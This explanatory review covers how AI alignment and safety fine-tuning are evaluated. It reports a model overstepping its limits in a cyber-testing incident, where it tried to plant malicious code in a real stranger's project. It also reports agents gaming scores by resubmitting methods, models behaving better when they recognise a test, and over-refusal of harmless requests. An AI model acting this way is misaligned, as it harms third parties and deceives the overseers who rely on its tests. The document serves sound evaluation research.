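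They tested each version for factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which here means offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. An AI judge, Llama-3.1-70B, did most of the grading. These are the shares of harmful requests that each version answered when it should have refused:

| Method | Prompts from the training source | BeaverTails prompts | DataAdvisor prompts |
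|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

On prompts from the training source, the models trained with the four methods score within seven points of one another. On DataAdvisor, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 44 points, so a safety test that used only prompts from the training source would not have shown most of the difference.

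The SFT row is harder to interpret because that model was not trained on any of the safety data. Its high rates may be due more to the missing data than to any weakness of SFT. A fair test of whether preference learning beats SFT would include a copy of the model trained by SFT on the good safety responses.

DPO had an advantage in safety, but not in every quality. It produced long answers, which made its refusals more helpful but its ordinary replies less concise. PPO balanced those two qualities best. Factuality was similar for all methods on familiar prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the share of answers at least as factual as the reference was 10 points lower for DPO and 19 points lower for PPO. If the five qualities were averaged into one score, the choice of weights could change which method ranked first.

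Most rates of refusing harmless requests were around 2% or lower, but Janiak and colleagues measured them on ordinary instructions, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. They didn't use harmless prompts with alarming words, like those in RewardBench. During tuning, they saw false refusals rise steeply when PPO moved too far from its starting model, so they limited the KL divergence. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, so the intervals don't reflect how much the results would change if someone trained the same models again.

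### One factor behind 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* uses a much wider test, with 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. In most scenarios, good behaviour has some downside. In one, the model has pointed out that a business plan loses money, and the user replies that they have been through a startup accelerator. The model passes only if it maintains its criticism despite this credential.

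An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 24 models on a scale of 1 to 5, and average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. A single factor explained 60.2% of the variance, and the next explained 7.8%.

The exception was self-preservation, which had a slightly negative relation to the factor (−0.113). With 24 models, that figure is too close to zero to support a conclusion in either direction. *Pressure Reveals Character* interprets it as better-aligned models showing less self-preservation, but a score of 5 on its scale means exemplary handling, so the negative sign would seem to mean that better-aligned models handle self-preservation slightly worse.

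Across the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's benchmark index, the general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability as measured by that index. Capability therefore accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor (0.72²). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, and the share from about 16% to 78%. A general test of ability gives a fair idea of which models will behave well here, but leaves much unexplained.

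A single strong factor is surprising, given the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found among safety tests. A likely reason is that all 904 scenarios share a judge, a design team and a format, and a shared format tends to make tests agree. Another possible reason, given in *Pressure Reveals Character*, is that developers who train for one kind of good behaviour tend to train for the others too. If so, the factor would reflect developers' habits, and a new fine-tuning method could still improve honesty without improving anything else.

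Even the best models had weaknesses that their average scores don't show. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first overall but scored 4.03 on robustness and 4.88 on safety. The study compares finished products, not training methods, so it is mainly useful to a fine-tuning paper as a test to run before and after training.

### Repairing ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the models before and after training. Each method got about 30 minutes on one processor and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

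For every failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the available room for improvement that the method used:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{best possible score}-\text{score before}}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to score well by exploiting one test. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 6% on a third, the ordinary average is 42%, but the geometric mean is 28%. The geometric mean would be zero if the method made no progress on the third.

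Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its items and 25 model responses. They checked four things:

1. The answers marked correct really were correct.
2. The benchmark differed from the others for that failure in subject, data source, scoring or setting.
3. Bad scores came from the behaviour in question, and not from models misunderstanding the task.
4. The test ran within about half an hour.

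They also required a starting score between 0.05 and 0.9. A model near zero may lack the ability needed for the test, and a model near the top has little room to improve. Reading 25 items won't reveal every fault, but it would probably have caught something like the bAbI questions on which nearly all models were marked wrong for following the instructions.

Each failure had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, which had to test the same mechanism in new material. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for instance, are different mechanisms, so a fix for one shouldn't have to pass a test of the other. The leading method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new conversations to provoke the failure. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, however, the improvement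 did not generalise. A gain that a fine-tuning paper reports on a single alignment benchmark may not generalise either.

To check for lost capability, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested each model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 200 IFEval prompts. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three fell entirely below the original model's. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and GSM8K scores did for seven. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

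All of those drops passed because the check is lenient. For a score near 70% on 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.2 points and the interval extends 6.4 points each way. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are almost 13 points apart. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would need a gap of only about 9 points, so it would probably have counted those five losses as real. The researchers say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

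The losses on IFEval also matter for alignment, because the model that deceives less may be worse at following a user's request for exactly three bullet points. Anyone claiming that one of these methods improved alignment in general would need to weigh that loss against the reduction in deception.

Noise also helps whoever makes the most attempts. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Human researchers who rerun training until a result looks good gain the same advantage. Petri's results are the safest evidence because they were not used to choose the winners.

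In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours optimising against this audit, so other tests might show a larger gap.

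### Can a test of the model support a claim about its use?

All these studies test a model in conditions that the researchers chose. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that this can't establish how well aligned a deployed system is. They write deployed behaviour as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

where *M* is the model, *S* is what developers build around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface), and *C* is the setting, including the users and any oversight. In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes the question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two systems behave differently though *M* is identical, so no test of *M* alone can distinguish them.

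Two trained coders rated how well 16 existing benchmarks cover eight aspects of interaction. None scored whether a response helps the user check it, for example by giving sources or stating what is uncertain. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. The 16 benchmarks include TruthfulQA, IFEval, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and RewardBench, so they account for much of the evidence that fine-tuning papers rely on.

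Vishwarupe and colleagues then gave three models four different sets of instructions and had coders rate 180 conversations. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o's rating was 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Each combination of model and instructions had only 15 conversations, but an effect as large as Claude's is unlikely to be due to chance.

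They respond to the objection that only tests of models are cheap and comparable by arguing that researchers could standardise the surrounding instructions too. Others may object that companies already monitor their products, but they reply that clicks and return visits measure the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. For example, people in the trial of the GPT-4o update that flattered its users had seemed to like it. They also accept that different criteria would have produced a different audit.

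A stronger reply is that a fine-tuning paper doesn't need to predict *B*. It needs the difference between two models in the same conditions:

$$\Delta=f(M_{\text{new}},S,C)-f(M_{\text{old}},S,C)$$

A difference found by holding *S* and *C* fixed, as in a controlled experiment, is evidence about the training, but it may not carry over to other conditions. Claude led GPT-4o by 0.09 without the instructions to support checking and by 1.67 with them. A fine-tuning method could likewise look useless with one set of instructions and valuable with another, so careful researchers would try several sets and limit their claims to those.

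The audit also left out broader tests of behaviour, such as Petri and *Pressure Reveals Character*. The latter scores whether a model expresses appropriate uncertainty, which is part of helping a user check an answer. The gap is therefore clearest in the popular benchmarks and may be smaller in tests designed for alignment.

### How a grader's errors hide a difference

Tests of behaviour usually need a judge, and the judge's errors can make two methods look more alike than they are. If a share *p* of responses is truly good and the judge gets each verdict wrong with probability *e*, the share that it marks as good is

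$$p_{\text{observed}}=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

Every true difference between two methods therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. Janiak and colleagues compared their judge with three human annotators. If the annotators were right and the judge's errors were random, a true difference of 10 points would look like this:

| Quality | Agreement with people | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 98.4% | 9.7 points |
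| Factuality | 77.6% | 5.5 points |
| Conciseness | 63.2% | 2.6 points |

The safety results are therefore much more trustworthy than the conciseness results. However, the annotators checked the judge on responses from four models other than the weaker LLaMA-7B copies, and one of those four was the judge itself. Agreement between the judge and the annotators might differ on the copies' responses.

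Systematic errors can create a difference between methods as well as shrink one. For example, a judge's preference for a certain style can produce a difference that more test prompts won't remove.

An AI judge can also agree with people about how well a model behaved but disagree about what it did wrong. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's average scores on 50 scenarios. But when the judge and the people listed what a model had done wrong, their lists scored only 0.11 on F1, a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. This figure is rough because only eight of the scenarios were clear failures, but it suggests that the judge's overall score deserves more trust than its account of a model's faults.

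### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

Some tests ask a model what is right instead of judging what it does. Ren and colleagues had already found that recognising a wrong action is different from avoiding it. The July 2026 incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows how widely the two can differ in one model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The worst was an attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats this as a failure of alignment, which includes respecting the limits a model has been given.

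During the run, the model had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

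After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in three models. The models' written reasoning mentioned real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model.

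The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, but the original targets were real, and Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking they were not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real.

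They suggest that alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training. If so, a fine-tuning method could raise a model's scores on ethics questions without changing how it behaves on such tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Watching what a model does has its own weakness, because the model may behave well only when it notices that someone is testing it. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate *r* when it doesn't notice, never misbehaves when it does, and notices in a share *q* of tests. The test then finds a rate of

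$$r_{\text{observed}}=(1-q)\,r$$

In a hypothetical example, two methods produce models that both misbehave 10% of the time, except when they recognise that they are being tested. If one model recognises half of the tests and the other recognises 90%, their observed rates of misbehaviour are 5% and 1%. The second model appears to misbehave one fifth as often as the first, but users would see no difference.

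Something like this may have happened in the replays. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the one that didn't attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets by citing its belief that they were simulated, whereas models that suspected a test of alignment generally held back. A comparison of methods should therefore report how often each model mentions a test and what kind of test it suspects. In their experiments on larger models, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, though a model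 can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### A comparison that could support the claim

These studies suggest what a paper would need to do before claiming that its method aligns models better:

1. Train every copy from the same base model, on the same examples and with the same amount of computing, and include a copy trained by plain SFT. Time spent generating responses counts as computing.
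2. Repeat each method with several random seeds, and decide in advance which checkpoint to test.
3. Use a judge with no connection to the training reward or the demonstrations, and compare its verdicts with people's on responses from these models.
4. Test conduct in several categories, including harmless requests that sound alarming and long tasks with tools.
5. Measure capability separately, leaving out tests such as TruthfulQA and IFEval that partly reflect behaviour.
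6. Ask how much better the model behaves than its capability would predict.

The last step needs a regression, which finds the usual relation between capability and alignment scores. A line fitted to models from many companies would be a poor guide, because those models differ in far more than capability. It is better to make control copies of the same base model by giving it different amounts of ordinary practice in maths and general knowledge. All the numbers from here on are invented. Suppose five control copies score as follows:

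| Control copy | Capability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 61 |
| 2 | 58 | 62 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 |
| 4 | 62 | 66 |
| 5 | 64 | 71 |

The averages are 60 and 65. The slope of the best-fitting line is the sum of the products of the two scores' distances from their averages, divided by the sum of the squared distances for capability:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{(-4)(-4)+(-2)(-3)+(0)(0)+(2)(1)+(4)(6)}{16+4+0+4+16}=\frac{48}{40}=1.2$$

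An extra point of capability normally brings 1.2 points of alignment. The adjusted score is whatever remains after subtracting the prediction:

$$\text{adjusted}=\text{alignment}-\big[65+1.2\,(\text{capability}-60)\big]$$

The next example compares plain SFT with two new methods, each method's scores averaged over five seeds. For simplicity, the capability score is also the leaderboard average.

| Method | Leaderboard | Alignment | Predicted alignment | Adjusted score |
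|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 60.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Method A | 63.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 | −0.2 |
| Method B | 60.2 | 70.0 | 65.2 | +4.8 |

Method A gains three points on the leaderboard, about twice the headline gain of Li and colleagues. Its alignment score rises by 3.4 points, slightly less than the 3.6 points that ordinary training in maths and general knowledge would have brought for the same gain in capability. Method B barely changes the leaderboard score, but the resulting model behaves much better than expected from its capability.

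The seeds show whether luck could explain this:

| Seed | Method A, adjusted | Method B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | +3.1 |
| 2 | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| 3 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| 4 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
| 5 | −0.7 | +4.2 |

A team that ran Method A only once, with seed 4, might have reported a small improvement. Over five seeds, the standard error is about 0.6 for each method. The line is also uncertain because it comes from only five control copies. Including that uncertainty raises the standard errors to about 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. Method B's gain is still about six times its standard error, while Method A's result can't be distinguished from zero.

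The categories give a less flattering picture of Method B:

| Category | Plain SFT | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| Resisting flattery | 58 | 55 | 66 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 70 | 79 | 80 |
| Helping with harmless requests that sound alarming | 75 | 74 | 66 |
| Completing tasks without cheating | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Average | 65.0 | 68.4 | 70.0 |

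The model trained with Method B is more honest and flatters less, but it refuses more harmless requests. Part of its gain in refusing harmful requests may just be extra caution. An accurate claim would list the categories that improved and the one that got worse.

Each category also needs its own line, because capability affects categories differently. If resistance to flattery falls by one point for every point of capability in the control copies, the predicted score for Method A is 58 − 3 = 55, which is what it scored. Method A would then have reduced resistance to flattery only as much as the added capability normally does.

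A paper should also publish the unadjusted score, because Method A's users get a better-behaved model whatever the cause. The unadjusted score shows which model behaves better, while the adjusted score shows whether the method improved alignment more than ordinary training in maths and general knowledge would have.
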